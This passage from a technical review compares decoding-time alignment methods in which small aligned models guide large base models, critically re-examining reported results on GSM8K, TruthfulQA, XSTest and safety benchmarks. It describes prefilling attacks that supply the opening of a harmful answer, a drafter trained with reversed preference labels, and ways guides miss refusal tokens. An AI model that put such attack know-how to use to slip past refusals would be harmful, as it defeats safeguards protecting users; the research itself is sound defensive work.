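| Guide and base model | Nudging | Nudging with a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen guiding Llama | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Qwen guiding Gemma | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Gemma guiding Llama | 0.59 | 0.55 |
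| Llama guiding Gemma | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The last pair lost nine points although its average intervention rate was already below 15%. Individual replies can exceed the cap even when the average is below it, and the cap then removes good words along with bad ones. The researchers conclude that a high intervention rate is a symptom of poor guidance, not its cause. They recommend measuring the rate on a small sample as an early warning about a pair of models.

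The 20% figure also does not apply to other kinds of guide. Hu and colleagues used a guide that re-ranks the base model's own candidates instead of writing words, and they usually got their best results when it acted on 20% to 80% of tokens.

The researchers also considered a simpler explanation, that guidance fails when the base model is unlikely to produce the guide's word itself. They measured how often the guide's suggestion was among the base model's 50 most likely tokens. Across the six benchmarks, the correlation between this overlap and performance ranged from −0.25 to 0.05 and was never significant. A stricter measure of overlap gave the same result. With nine pairs, however, a correlation has to reach about ±0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test rules out a very strong effect of overlap but not a moderate one.

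### Blending the two distributions

The method that the researchers propose, BlendIn, uses the same trigger as Nudging, with a default threshold of 0.4. When the base model's highest probability is below that, BlendIn mixes the two models' distributions and writes the most probable token in the mixture:

P_blend(w) = α·P_guide(w) + (1 − α)·P_base(w).

The weight α depends on how confident each model is:

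α = p_g / (p_b + p_g) + 0.1·P_base(t_g), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Here p_g and p_b are the highest probabilities in the guide's and the base model's distributions, and t_g is the guide's top token. The second term gives the guide slightly more weight if the base model also assigns t_g a reasonably high probability.

Suppose the base model gives "1969" a probability of 0.38 and "1968" 0.20, while the guide gives "1968" 0.40 and "1969" 0.35. Nudging would write "1968". BlendIn sets α to 0.53, which gives "1969" a blended probability of 0.36 and "1968" 0.31, so it writes "1969". If the guide instead gives "1968" 0.90 and "1969" 0.05, α rises to 0.72 and BlendIn writes "1968", as Nudging would.

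The formula can only overrule a guide that is unsure. A rival word can have a probability of at most 1 − p_g under the guide and less than 0.4 under the base model, so the guide's top word always wins once p_g exceeds about 0.63, at least if the models share a vocabulary. The researchers describe the weighting as "quality-aware", but it measures confidence, and a guide can be confident and wrong.

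BlendIn also does not intervene when the base model is confident. In the harmful-request example, the blended distribution would favour the refusal by 0.54 to 0.46, but BlendIn never computes it because the base model's confidence is 0.90.

### How strong the evidence for BlendIn is

The paper reports relative improvements over Nudging of up to 50%, measured on samples of 100 items. The 50% gain is a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 on XSTest, or five more prompts, and a reported gain of 33% comes from a single additional prompt. The researchers also ran three pairs on the full test sets. Each cell gives Nudging's score first and BlendIn's second.

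| Benchmark | Guide and base model | Sample of 100 | Full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen, Llama | 0.27 / 0.31 | 0.29 / 0.29 |
| GSM8K | Qwen, Gemma | 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| GSM8K | Llama, Gemma | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.59 / 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen, Llama | 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.47 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen, Gemma | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.44 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama, Gemma | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
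| XSTest | Qwen, Llama | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| XSTest | Qwen, Gemma | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.47 / 0.48 |
| XSTest | Llama, Gemma | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.90 / 0.90 |

On the full sets, six of the nine comparisons show no difference to two decimal places, and the largest gain is two points. All the gains are smaller than the margins of error on the individual scores, although a prompt-by-prompt comparison of the methods might detect a small difference. BlendIn did not score below Nudging in any of the nine comparisons, so it appears harmless, but these results give little reason to expect a benefit.

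The XSTest scores are hard to interpret. The score for the same pair and method changes from 0.10 to 0.90, which sampling error cannot explain. In the smaller test, the Llama and Gemma guides alone scored 0.94 and 0.96, while the fully aligned large models, which the researchers treat as an upper bound, scored only 0.15 and 0.14. The two tests may have used different scoring rules, or the small-sample table may combine scores from two rules.

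The paper reports accuracy on XSTest without saying which replies count as correct. XSTest is meant to detect exaggerated safety behaviour, such as refusing to explain how to kill a computer process, and has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The margins of error in the full test correspond to about 250 prompts. If those were the safe ones, a high score would mean that the model answers harmless questions but would not measure whether it refuses harmful ones.

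The results for Qwen guiding Llama on GSM8K conflict in a similar way. BlendIn's default settings score 0.29 in the full test but 0.12 in a separate table comparing settings, which is also described as using the full set. In that second table, a threshold of 0.5 scores 0.32, and the defaults score worst or tie for worst on both GSM8K and TruthfulQA. If 0.12 is the correct figure, BlendIn did much worse than Nudging on this pair.

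### A guide that checks every word

A guide can check every token, not only those where the base model has low confidence. MARA, the method in *Token-level Accept or Reject* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), does this with a network of only about 4 million parameters. The network takes as input the large model's internal representation of the text with a proposed token, then accepts or rejects that token. It does not generate text itself.

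The program goes through the large model's candidates in order of probability and adds the first one that the guide accepts. If the guide rejects all but the last, the program adds the last one automatically. Suppose there are three candidates and the guide accepts the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.7. The first then enters the text 20% of the time, the second 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, and the third the remaining 24%. In a test on a small Llama model, the guide accepted the first candidate 66% to 74% of the time.

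MARA can correct some confident mistakes. Its candidates are the most probable tokens, taken in order until their combined probability reaches 0.95. In the harmful-request example, both words are candidates, so the guide can reject the harmful one even though its probability is 0.90. If that probability were 0.97, the harmful word would be the only candidate and would be added to the output automatically.

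Unlike Nudging, MARA requires training. Zhang and colleagues trained the guide by reinforcement learning, with one model scoring helpfulness and another scoring harm. The balance between these scores strongly affects the result. The table shows how MARA changed Mistral-7B-v0.1 on SafeRLHF, a set of safety prompts. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons won against the unaided model minus the percentage lost.

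| Weight of helpfulness score to harm score | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | +29.7 | −26.1 |
| 2 to 1 | −16.6 | +28.7 |
| 1 to 1 | −37.5 | +49.3 |
| 0 to 1 | −55.8 | +63.8 |

No setting improved both measures on this benchmark. A guide that checks every word can therefore make a model safer but considerably less helpful, and one reason to have the guide act less often is to reduce that loss of helpfulness.

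### Acting only when the guide is certain

*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, published in September 2026, reports that MARA's guide is close to a coin flip at most positions, on both general and safety prompts. Its method, TUSA, keeps the same guide but uses it only when the guide is relatively certain and the proposed word is informative. A score with two factors, R = C × S, determines when the guide is used.

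C measures the guide's certainty as ln 2 − H, where H is the entropy of its choice between accepting and rejecting. C is 0 when the two options are equally likely and 0.69 when the guide is completely certain. S measures how informative a word is by how few documents in a large collection contain it, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Words such as "the" score near 0 and rare words near 1.

TUSA compares R with a moving threshold, a constant times the average R of the last ten tokens. For example, a guide that favours rejection by 0.9 to 0.1 has C = 0.37, so R is 0.29 for a word with S = 0.8 and 0.007 for a word with S = 0.02. If the recent average is 0.10 and the constant is 0.5, the threshold is 0.05, and the guide's verdict counts only for the first word. If the guide rejects a word, R is calculated again for the next candidate, and a common word may then fall below the threshold and go in without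 the guide's approval.

Because the threshold moves, the guide only has to be certain relative to its recent record. If the recent average is 0.01, the threshold falls to 0.005. A word with S = 0.8 can exceed that when the guide gives one option a probability of just 57% and the other 43%. This helps explain why TUSA still used the guide for 27% to 57% of tokens on ordinary instructions, where there should be less to correct, compared with 31% to 67% on the safety benchmarks.

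The filter for informative words may also miss the decision to refuse. Many words that change a reply's direction, such as "not", "can't" and "sorry", are common. The researchers argue that high certainty can make up for a low S, but C cannot exceed 0.69, so at a threshold of 0.05 any word with S below about 0.07 is not checked, however certain the guide is.

The paper's example is a request for help creating a deceptive online persona. The model replies "I can't assist with that request" at the start, and the guide acted on 9 of the reply's 58 tokens. These included "assist", "theft" and "illegal", but not "can't", so the large model started the refusal without the guide's intervention.

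The large model could do so because it was already aligned. The paper calls its large models base models, but an appendix identifies all five as instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral. Zhang and colleagues also used instruction-tuned models and left "Instruct" out of their names. The results for both methods therefore come from adjusting aligned models, and they don't show whether a 4-million-parameter guide could make an untuned model follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

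### What TUSA gained and lost

TUSA skipped the guide's verdict at roughly half of all positions, but generation took about as long as with MARA, so any advantage has to come from better replies. The guide must still run at every step to measure its certainty, and the large model accounts for 94% of the generation time anyway.

The paper reports average net win rates of 7.8 points on SafeRLHF, 8.8 on BeaverTails and 9.6 on HarmfulQA, three sets of safety prompts. The net win rate is the share of replies that beat the opponent's minus the share that lose. A reply wins only if it is both more helpful and less harmful, and loses only if it is worse on both. Each average covers three opponents, including ConfPO, a method that trains the large model itself.

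| TUSA's opponent | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided model | 9.6 | 11.3 | 13.6 |
| ConfPO | 7.0 | 10.9 | 11.7 |
| MARA | 6.9 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Average of the three | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.6 |

Only the comparison with MARA isolates the effect of acting less often, and the gains in that comparison are smaller. They also combine two different effects. Each cell in the next table gives TUSA's net win rate against MARA, first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness.

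| Large model | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | +36.2 / −5.5 | +28.3 / −11.6 | +17.2 / −7.2 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | +13.6 / +4.5 | +28.9 / −19.6 | +11.9 / −6.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +6.0 / −1.5 | +7.1 / −10.1 | +9.0 / −5.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +3.0 / +3.5 | −2.0 / +12.6 | +3.5 / +11.1 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | +3.0 / +4.0 | +8.0 / −0.6 | +0.4 / +1.6 |

With the Mistral models, using the guide less made replies more helpful but reduced harmlessness in eight of nine cells. With the Llama models, harmlessness rose in five of six. The paper's largest gain over MARA, 15.6 points for Mistral-7B-v0.1 on SafeRLHF, comes from 61 wins, 30 losses and 108 ties. The abstract presents it as an improvement in safety preference, although harmlessness fell by 5.5 points and helpfulness rose by 36.2.

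Many of the other differences are small relative to the number of prompts. On SafeRLHF, Llama 3.2-3B gained 4.0 points over MARA (61 wins and 53 losses in 199 comparisons), with a standard error of about 5.4 points. The paper marks this result as statistically significant, but its test measures variation over three runs and doesn't account for the choice of prompts.

Another concern is that the guide was trained on the same kind of scores used to judge the results. The researchers scored replies with the two Beaver-7B models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, and Zhang and colleagues had trained the guide to do well on those models' scores. A guide trained this way can learn the scorers' quirks as well as the qualities they are meant to measure. This probably matters less when comparing TUSA with MARA, since both use the same guide, than when comparing TUSA with the unaided model or ConfPO.

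The researchers checked the judge against human ratings of 100 replies. The judge agreed with the human ratings 81% of the time on helpfulness and 87% on harmlessness, while GPT-4o agreed 79% and 91% of the time. When GPT-4 judged the comparison with the largest gain over MARA, the result was similar, with a 17.6-point gain overall and a 2-point loss in harmlessness.

TUSA beat a version that applied guidance to the same share of tokens at random by 7.9, 12.2 and 6.0 points on the three safety benchmarks, so its choice of tokens matters. But when the researchers removed the informative-word factor and kept only the guide's certainty, the gain over MARA fell from 4.5–11 points to 0–4.5 points. They don't report a test with only the word factor, so it is unclear how much certainty contributes.

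### Which model's confidence should decide

A trigger can use the base model's uncertainty, the guide's certainty, or both. The table shows when each type of trigger would use the guide's word if the two models prefer different words.

| Base model | Guide | Base unsure | Guide certain | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Certain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unsure | Unsure | Yes | No | No |
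| Confident | Certain | No | Yes | No |
| Confident | Unsure | No | No | No |

Requiring both conditions avoids weak guidance in the second row but, like Nudging, misses the harmful word in the third. Relying only on the guide's confidence would catch that word, but it would also let the guide replace a correct date whenever it gave a wrong one high probability. The guide's token probability can be high in both cases, so confidence alone cannot distinguish them.

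Hu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for using the base model's uncertainty. Their guide, a value model, estimates how good a reply will be if a given token comes next. At a selected position, the program multiplies each candidate's probability by e^(βV), where V is the estimate and β sets the strength of the adjustment, and then rescales the results. With β = 1, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and the second's value is one point higher, the first token's share of their combined probability falls from 63% to 38%.

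Tests on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, using 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, compared several ways of choosing the positions at which to intervene: at random, at the start of the reply, by the base model's entropy, and by how far back in the text the model's attention reached. Entropy gave the best results at nearly every intervention rate. In further tests with more models, the best entropy threshold was usually close to 1.0, and intervening on every token was often worse than intervening on only some.

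Unlike the TUSA experiments, this work included models without alignment training. With guidance, Llama-3 base models matched their instruction-tuned versions on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty. The scores came from a reward model in the same series as the one used to train the guide, although a check with GPT-4o on some settings showed similar trends. The comparison didn't include the guide's certainty as a trigger.

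*To Intervene or Not* tested a version of Nudging that accepted the guide's word at an uncertain position only if the guide was more confident than the base model and the word was among the base model's leading candidates. When Gemma guided Gemma, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 0.66 with ordinary Nudging to 0.41. When Qwen guided Llama, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 0.48 to 0.22. The paper tested both filters together, so the results don't show which one caused the drops. The second filter would block words to which the base model gives a low probability, and these may include the words where guidance would help most.

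For safety, it may help to consider a word's position as well as the base model's confidence. Hu and colleagues found that using the guide only on the first tokens of a reply was competitive on harmful requests when the guide acted rarely, but this approach soon stopped improving as the guide acted more often, and it did worse on ordinary instructions. A program could always consult the guide on the first few words, then consult it only when the base model is uncertain. This would add a few calls per reply, but in the harmful-request example it would bring in the guide at the word that matters. Hu and colleagues did not test this combination, and it would still miss a base model that begins with a refusal and then confidently turns to the harmful answer.

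## Drafting with an aligned model, and other ways to combine the two

In speculative decoding, a small aligned model can write a draft for a large base model to check. This might be faster than generating with the base model alone, but it does not give the output aligned behaviour, because the standard acceptance test makes the output follow the base model's distribution. Some researchers have therefore changed the test, and others have divided the writing between the models differently. Their experiments cover instruction-following and safety, but the evidence for one method comes only from reasoning problems, and some of the large models had already been through alignment training.

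### An aligned drafter and a base verifier

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and the reply can begin in only two ways. The aligned drafter declines with probability 0.9 and the base verifier with probability 0.2. Both numbers are invented.

The standard test accepts a drafted refusal with probability 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, so 0.9 × 0.22 = 20% of all replies are drafted refusals that pass the test. It always accepts a drafted harmful opening, because the verifier gives that opening more probability than the drafter does. For the same reason, every replacement for a rejected refusal is a harmful opening. The probability of a refusal is therefore exactly 0.2, as it would be without the drafter, and the test rejects 70% of the drafts.

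Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss of efficiency in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*. Alignment training of a 125-million-parameter OPT drafter cut the acceptance rate from 0.33 to 0.08 when the verifier was an untuned 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model. With a 350-million-parameter drafter and a 13-billion-parameter verifier, the rate fell from 0.42 to 0.13.

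The same property protects an aligned verifier from a harmful drafter. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, trained a drafter on human preference data with the labels reversed, so that it favoured the replies people had rejected. This drafter was then paired with an unchanged three-billion-parameter Llama model under greedy decoding. All 4,006 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those produced with an ordinary drafter.

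In a separate comparison, Kadadekar ran three verifiers with and without ordinary drafters. About 9% of the outputs differed, which Kadadekar attributes to rounding in 16-bit arithmetic, but only 10 of 2,859 switched between safe and unsafe. Kadadekar makes no claim about sampling at higher temperatures. A lenient acceptance test could also let through some of the drafter's behaviour, good or bad. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) examines this by comparing six lossy methods with exact decoding on safety and utility benchmarks.

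### Keeping the more confident model's word

The Diff rule, which Narasimhan and colleagues use in their speculative cascades, defers to the verifier only if the verifier's highest probability exceeds the drafter's by more than α. In the example, the drafter's highest probability is 0.9 and the verifier's is 0.8, so the rule keeps the drafter's distribution. The test then rejects nothing, and the system declines with probability 0.9.

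This result is derived from the published formulas, not from an experiment, and it depends on α and the two models' probabilities. Suppose the base model gives the harmful opening a probability of 0.97. With α = 0.05, the rule defers to the base model, and the reply declines only 3% of the time. With α = 0.1, the rule keeps the drafter's distribution, and the reply declines 90% of the time. But the higher setting also keeps more of the drafter's mistakes. If the drafter gives "1968" a probability of 0.70 and the base model gives the correct date, "1969", a probability of 0.78, the rule defers to the base model at α = 0.05 but keeps the wrong date at α = 0.1.

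The token-specific rule, which did best in the Gemma experiments, would be harmful here. It accepts a drafted token only if the verifier gives it a high enough probability. At α = 0.3, the cut-off in the original example is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the rule rejects a refusal, which the base model gives a probability of only 0.2. It then redistributes the drafter's 0.9 probability of refusing according to the base model's probabilities. The resulting probability of a refusal is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, slightly lower than with the base model alone.

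Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*, tested a close relative of Diff as a baseline for their own method. At every token, they ran both a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and an untuned 70-billion-parameter one, and took whichever model's top choice had the higher probability. With greedy decoding, this gives the same text as Diff with α = 0, although running both models at every token saves no time.

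On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each reply with one from an older model, the combination won 64.1% of comparisons, the small model alone 69.3% and the large model alone 11.6%. On 200 GSM8K problems, with a small model fine-tuned for that task, the combination solved 38.0%, the small model 34.5% and the large model 13.5%. The combination therefore kept most of the small model's ability to follow instructions but gained little from the large model. Neither test measured refusals.

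### Arithmetic on every token

Proxy tuning, which Fei's team compared with Nudging, does not choose between the models but applies the small model's change from alignment training to the large one:

P(x) ∝ P_base(x) × P_tuned(x) / P_untuned(x).

P_untuned and P_tuned are the small model's distributions before and after the training, and ∝ means that the program rescales the results to sum to 1. In practice, the program adds and subtracts the models' raw scores, which gives the same result. Mitchell and colleagues arrived at the same formula, which they called emulated fine-tuning. The table applies the formula to the harmful request, using an invented untuned small model that declines with probability 0.3.

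| | Declines | Begins a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Small model before tuning | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Small model after tuning | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Tuned divided by untuned | 3.00 | 0.14 |
| Base model times this ratio | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| After rescaling | 0.84 | 0.16 |

Tuning multiplied the small model's odds of declining by 21, and the formula multiplies the large model's odds by the same factor, however confident the large model is. A base model that begins a harmful answer with probability 0.9 would decline with probability 0.70 after the adjustment. A trigger that acts only when the base model's confidence falls below 0.4 would not have acted in this case.

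The formula also partly separates behaviour from knowledge. Rules that compare only the base model and the guide cannot do this. If the small model gives the wrong date a probability of 0.6 both before and after tuning, the ratio is 1 and the date's weight relative to other unaffected tokens stays the same. An error can still enter the text if tuning changed the small model's probabilities for the dates.

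Proxy tuning needs a third model and more computation. For a reply of L tokens, it runs the large model L times and each of the two small models L times. It multiplies probabilities token by token, so all three models need the same vocabulary and must expose their probabilities.

The models also need similar pre-training. Shen and colleagues applied proxy tuning to Llemma-34B, a model with extra pre-training in mathematics. It solved 30.0% of the GSM8K problems when the tuned and untuned small models were versions of Llama-7B, and 58.5% when they were versions of Llemma-7B. The change that tuning makes to a general-purpose model may therefore be a poor estimate of the change a specialist model needs.

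### Drafting towards the adjusted distribution

Reward-shifted speculative sampling, the method that Li and colleagues propose, tries to reach the same adjusted distribution by drafting. They first fine-tune a small model on preferred replies, then train a copy of it further on pairs of better and worse replies. The copy drafts the text. The large base model checks each drafted token x, but the acceptance probability is

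min(1, P_base(x) / P_untuned(x)).

In this formula, P_untuned is the small model before the preference training. The standard test would divide by the drafter's own probability, P_tuned, and so penalise a refusal because the drafter had learned to favour it. After a rejection, the method samples a replacement in proportion to

max(0, P_tuned(x) × [P_base(x) / P_untuned(x) − 1]).

Li and colleagues present a proof that the output follows the distribution RLHF would ideally produce, which balances high reward against staying close to the base model. This distribution is proportional to P_base(x) × exp(r(x)/β), where r is the reward and β controls the balance. The proof assumes that preference training multiplied the small model's probabilities by exp(r/β). Replacing that factor with P_tuned/P_untuned gives the formula for proxy tuning.

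However, the proof omits the rescaling step. It treats the products before rescaling as if they added up to 1, but with the numbers in the table the two products add up to 0.71. The drafter proposes a refusal 90% of the time, and the test accepts two-thirds of these. Every replacement is a harmful opening, because the replacement formula gives a refusal zero weight, so the reply is a refusal with probability 0.60, below the target of 0.84. In this example the method moves the base model most of the way to the target.

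The experiments used HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model scored the replies. Each cell in the table below gives the average score and the seconds per reply. Best-of-N generates ten replies with Llama or five with OPT, and keeps the one that a smaller reward model scores highest.

| Large model | Alone | Standard speculative sampling | Reward-shifted | Best-of-N |
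|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.63 / 6.5 | 5.74 / 7.6 | 6.14 / 10.7 | 6.37 / 58.0 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.21 / 5.5 | 2.00 / 3.1 | 3.88 / 7.8 | 3.28 / 22.7 |
| OPT-13B | 3.13 / 9.5 | 3.85 / 14.9 | 4.06 / 13.6 | 3.49 / 69.4 |

The reward-shifted method scored higher than the large model alone in all three rows. The paper reports speed-ups of 2.9 to 5.4 times over Best-of-N, but the method took about 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as the large model alone.

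The scores are also too unstable to show how much alignment improved. Standard speculative sampling samples from the same distribution as the large model alone, so it should score the same, but it scored 1.21 lower with OPT-6.7B and 0.72 higher with OPT-13B. Gaps of that size suggest noise in a single run or a fault in the implementation, and they are as large as the method's gains of 0.51 to 0.93. Two versions of Llama-3-8B with full alignment training scored only 4.85 and 5.62, no better than the untuned model. A single score also cannot show whether the method made replies safer, more helpful or neither.

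### Switching when the models disagree

*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) addresses a weakness in models that already refuse harmful requests. Many of these models rely on the first few words of a refusal, so if an attacker supplies the start of a harmful answer, known as a prefilling attack, the model often continues it. Developers can train a model to recover from such a start, but doing so for every large model is expensive. Wang and colleagues trained only TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model, and used it to guide models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

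The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model computes its probabilities for all of them in parallel. The program then chooses each output token from a combined score:

P_large(x) + α × [P_small(x) − P_large(x)].

The large model keeps the small model's drafted tokens only until one differs from the token it would choose. The share of matches over a short run of tokens, called the match ratio, indicates how far the models agree. The ratio should be high on harmless requests, where both models should start to help, and lower on harmful ones, where the small model should refuse while the large one complies.

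A high ratio keeps the program in a mode that favours usefulness. This mode mostly considers tokens that rank highly in both models, falls back on the large model if the overlap leaves out that model's top choices, and uses α = 0.3 for the Llama models. A low ratio switches the program to a safety mode, which considers the top tokens of either model and raises α to 0.8. If the large model declines with probability 0.2 and the small one with 0.9, the combined score for declining is 0.41 in the first mode and 0.76 in the second. With greedy decoding and a choice only between complying and declining, the program complies in the first mode and declines in the second.

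Generation begins in the mode that favours usefulness, so the program may write several tokens before it detects a problem. The small model must therefore be trained to recover from harmful openings. The next table shows the share of prefilling attacks that succeeded when the attacker supplied 20 tokens, and the effect on GSM8K scores and speed.

| Large model | Attacks: unaided | Attacks: with small model | GSM8K: unaided / with small model | Time per token, relative to unaided |
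|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 34.2% | 5.8% | 15.9 / 13.7 | 0.89 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 32.4% | 5.5% | 32.3 / 26.5 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-7b | 68.8% | 10.3% | 24.6 / 22.4 | 0.92 |

Training the large model itself reduced successful attacks to 4.5% for Llama-2-7b-chat and 26.7% for Vicuna. The guided models did nearly as well for Llama-2-7b-chat and better for Vicuna. On XSTest, the rate at which Llama-2-7b-chat refused harmless requests rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%, according to a model judge. The clearest loss was in mathematics, where the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell by almost a fifth.

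All three large models had already learned to follow instructions, so these results don't show what would happen with an untuned base model. Such a model would often open even harmless replies differently from its guide, so a low match ratio would be a weaker sign of danger, and the program might enter safety mode unnecessarily.

### Checking drafts with a reward model

An acceptance test can also use a model that scores the text directly. In *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a small model drafts one step of a solution, such as a line of algebra. A process reward model, which scores individual steps, then rates the draft. If the score is high enough, the program keeps the step. Otherwise, the large model writes a new one, which the program adds without another check.

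For a possible step y, the resulting distribution is

P(y) = ω(y) P_small(y) + ν P_large(y).

Here ω(y) is the chance of accepting y, and ν is the overall chance that the small model's draft is rejected. Liao and colleagues prove that a threshold on the reward, which makes ω either 0 or 1, gives the highest expected reward for a limited number of calls to the large model. They report up to 4.4 times less computation than with the large model alone, and average accuracy up to 3.5 points higher than with standard speculative decoding. The tests covered mathematics and other reasoning tasks but did not measure safety, and the models in the example pair were instruction-tuned.

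In principle, the reward model could score safety instead. Suppose it accepts every refusal of the harmful request and rejects every harmful opening. The aligned drafter declines 90% of the time. The base model writes replacements for the other 10% of openings, and a fifth of those are refusals, so the overall refusal rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. If the base model drafts and the aligned model writes the replacements, the rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9, which is also 0.92. The order doesn't matter here because the reward model determines which openings are acceptable, so the result is only as good as the reward model.

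The published theory assumes that the large model's steps earn at least as much reward, on average, as the small model's. This is reasonable for mathematics but may be false for a base model graded on safety. *SafeSpec* (2026) instead builds a small safety classifier into the verification step, so one run of the verifier checks both the draft's quality and its safety. It reports fewer successful attacks while keeping the speed advantage on harmless requests.

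### Letting the small model write the opening

If alignment matters most in the first words, as Lin and colleagues found, a small aligned model could write only the beginning of a reply. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this called weak-to-strong decoding. The small model drafts a reply, and the large base model computes the probability of each drafted token. As soon as the probabilities of the recent tokens are high enough, the base model takes over and writes the rest.

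To measure this, the program takes the geometric mean of the base model's probabilities for the last w drafted tokens and switches when

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_w)^(1/w) ≥ γ.

The default settings are w = 6 and γ = 0.8. Suppose the base model gives the last six tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.90. Their geometric mean is 0.806, which is above γ, so the base model takes over. If the 0.60 were 0.50, the mean would be 0.782 and the small model would continue generating.

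Weak-to-strong decoding measures how well the base model predicts the aligned model's words, whereas Nudging measures the base model's confidence in its own preferred word. A base model that is confident in a harmful opening would therefore not take over at the start, because it would give the drafted refusal a low probability. The method's weakness is that the aligned model never returns after the switch, so it cannot correct a base model that later departs from the aligned opening.

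Song and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and paired it with three base models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. The results for Llama-3.1-70B are typical. The first two rows show how often a reward model preferred the reply to a reference answer, and the third shows length-adjusted wins against another model's replies.

| Test | Base model | Prompt from Lin's team | Small model writes the opening |
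|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 47.73% | 81.72% | 98.49% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 67.86% | 86.57% | 95.71% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended instructions) | 2.48% | 9.82% | 23.65% |
| MT-Bench (conversations, out of 10) | 6.14 | 5.61 | 7.57 |

Much of these large gains may come from the small model. On HH-RLHF, the draft and the whole reply had the same 512-token limit, so the small model could write the entire answer if the base model never became confident enough. The main comparison also has no row for the small model alone. On AlpacaEval 2, stricter conditions for switching improved the scores, so replies tended to do better when the small model wrote more of them.

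On mathematics, the switch to the base model came earlier, and the result depended largely on the base model's ability. With four worked examples in the prompt, Gemma-2-27B's GSM8K score rose from 82.56% on its own to 85.52% with the small aligned model's openings, while Llama-3.1-70B's rose only from 82.34% to 82.49%. The untuned Gemma-2-2B improved from 33.59% to 39.12%, far below the small aligned model's own score of 77.26%. A good opening helped this weak base model but could not supply the reasoning for the rest of the solution.

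Generation took 0.84 to 1.03 times as long per token as with the base model alone. The two models don't need to share a vocabulary, since a Llama model wrote the openings for Gemma. An ordinary instruction-tuned model can also be the drafter, though it improved AlpacaEval 2 scores less than the specially trained one did.

### Learning when to hand over

All the methods so far combine the models using a formula or a fixed test. Co-LLM, the main proposal from Shen and colleagues, instead learns from examples when to switch models. A small model generates text by default and defers individual tokens to a larger or more specialised one. The small model learns to follow instructions or do a particular task, while the large model stays unchanged.

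A small addition to the default model uses its internal representation of the text to compute g, the probability of handing over the next token. Training raises the probability of the correct token under a mixture of the two models:

P(x) = (1 − g) P_small(x) + g P_large(x).

Suppose the correct token is "1969", and the small model gives it a probability of 0.2 while the large model gives it 0.8. If the large model's weight in the mixture, g, is 0.5, the mixture gives the token 0.50. Raising g to 0.9 increases this to 0.74, so training encourages a handover to the large model in similar contexts. Training also adjusts the small model. Nobody has to label which model should write which token, although it helps to start with a rough guess that marks the tokens the large model predicts correctly and the small one does not.

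During generation, the program switches to the large model when g exceeds a threshold chosen for the task. With general instructions, the small model often wrote the outline of an answer, such as a numbered list, and the large model filled in facts. Nudging is meant to divide the work in the same way, but here the aligned model is the default, and the large model contributes where it can improve the answer.

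| Llama-2 models | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70b, untuned | 11.6% | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| 7b, fine-tuned | 69.3% | 34.5% | 7.6% |
| Co-LLM, small model only | 70.6% | 33.0% | 6.4% |
| Co-LLM, both models | 71.9% | 45.0% | 15.1% |
| Proxy tuning | 72.3% | 52.5% | 17.3% |
| 70b, fine-tuned | 78.6% | 52.5% | 11.7% |

Access to the large model raised the GSM8K score by 12 points but the AlpacaEval score by only 1.3. Proxy tuning scored higher on all three benchmarks, though it needs more runs of both the large and small models. Co-LLM did better than the rule that takes the more confident model's token, which suggests that it is worth training a model to decide when to defer. The Co-LLM evaluation included no safety test, so these results don't show whether the small model would generate the start of a refusal itself or defer to the large model.

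The large model can also make the answer worse when it takes over. In one recipe, an untuned assistant's mistake led to a list that repeated "1 cup chopped" until the answer was useless. The best share of tokens to hand over varied between tasks, and performance fell when either model wrote nearly everything. Shen and colleagues suggest a future version that could undo a bad handover.

### What each method needs

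The methods place different demands on an operator, as the table shows. "Distributions" means probabilities over the vocabulary. Nudging is included for comparison.

| Method | Models | Training | Access to probabilities | Cost of generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
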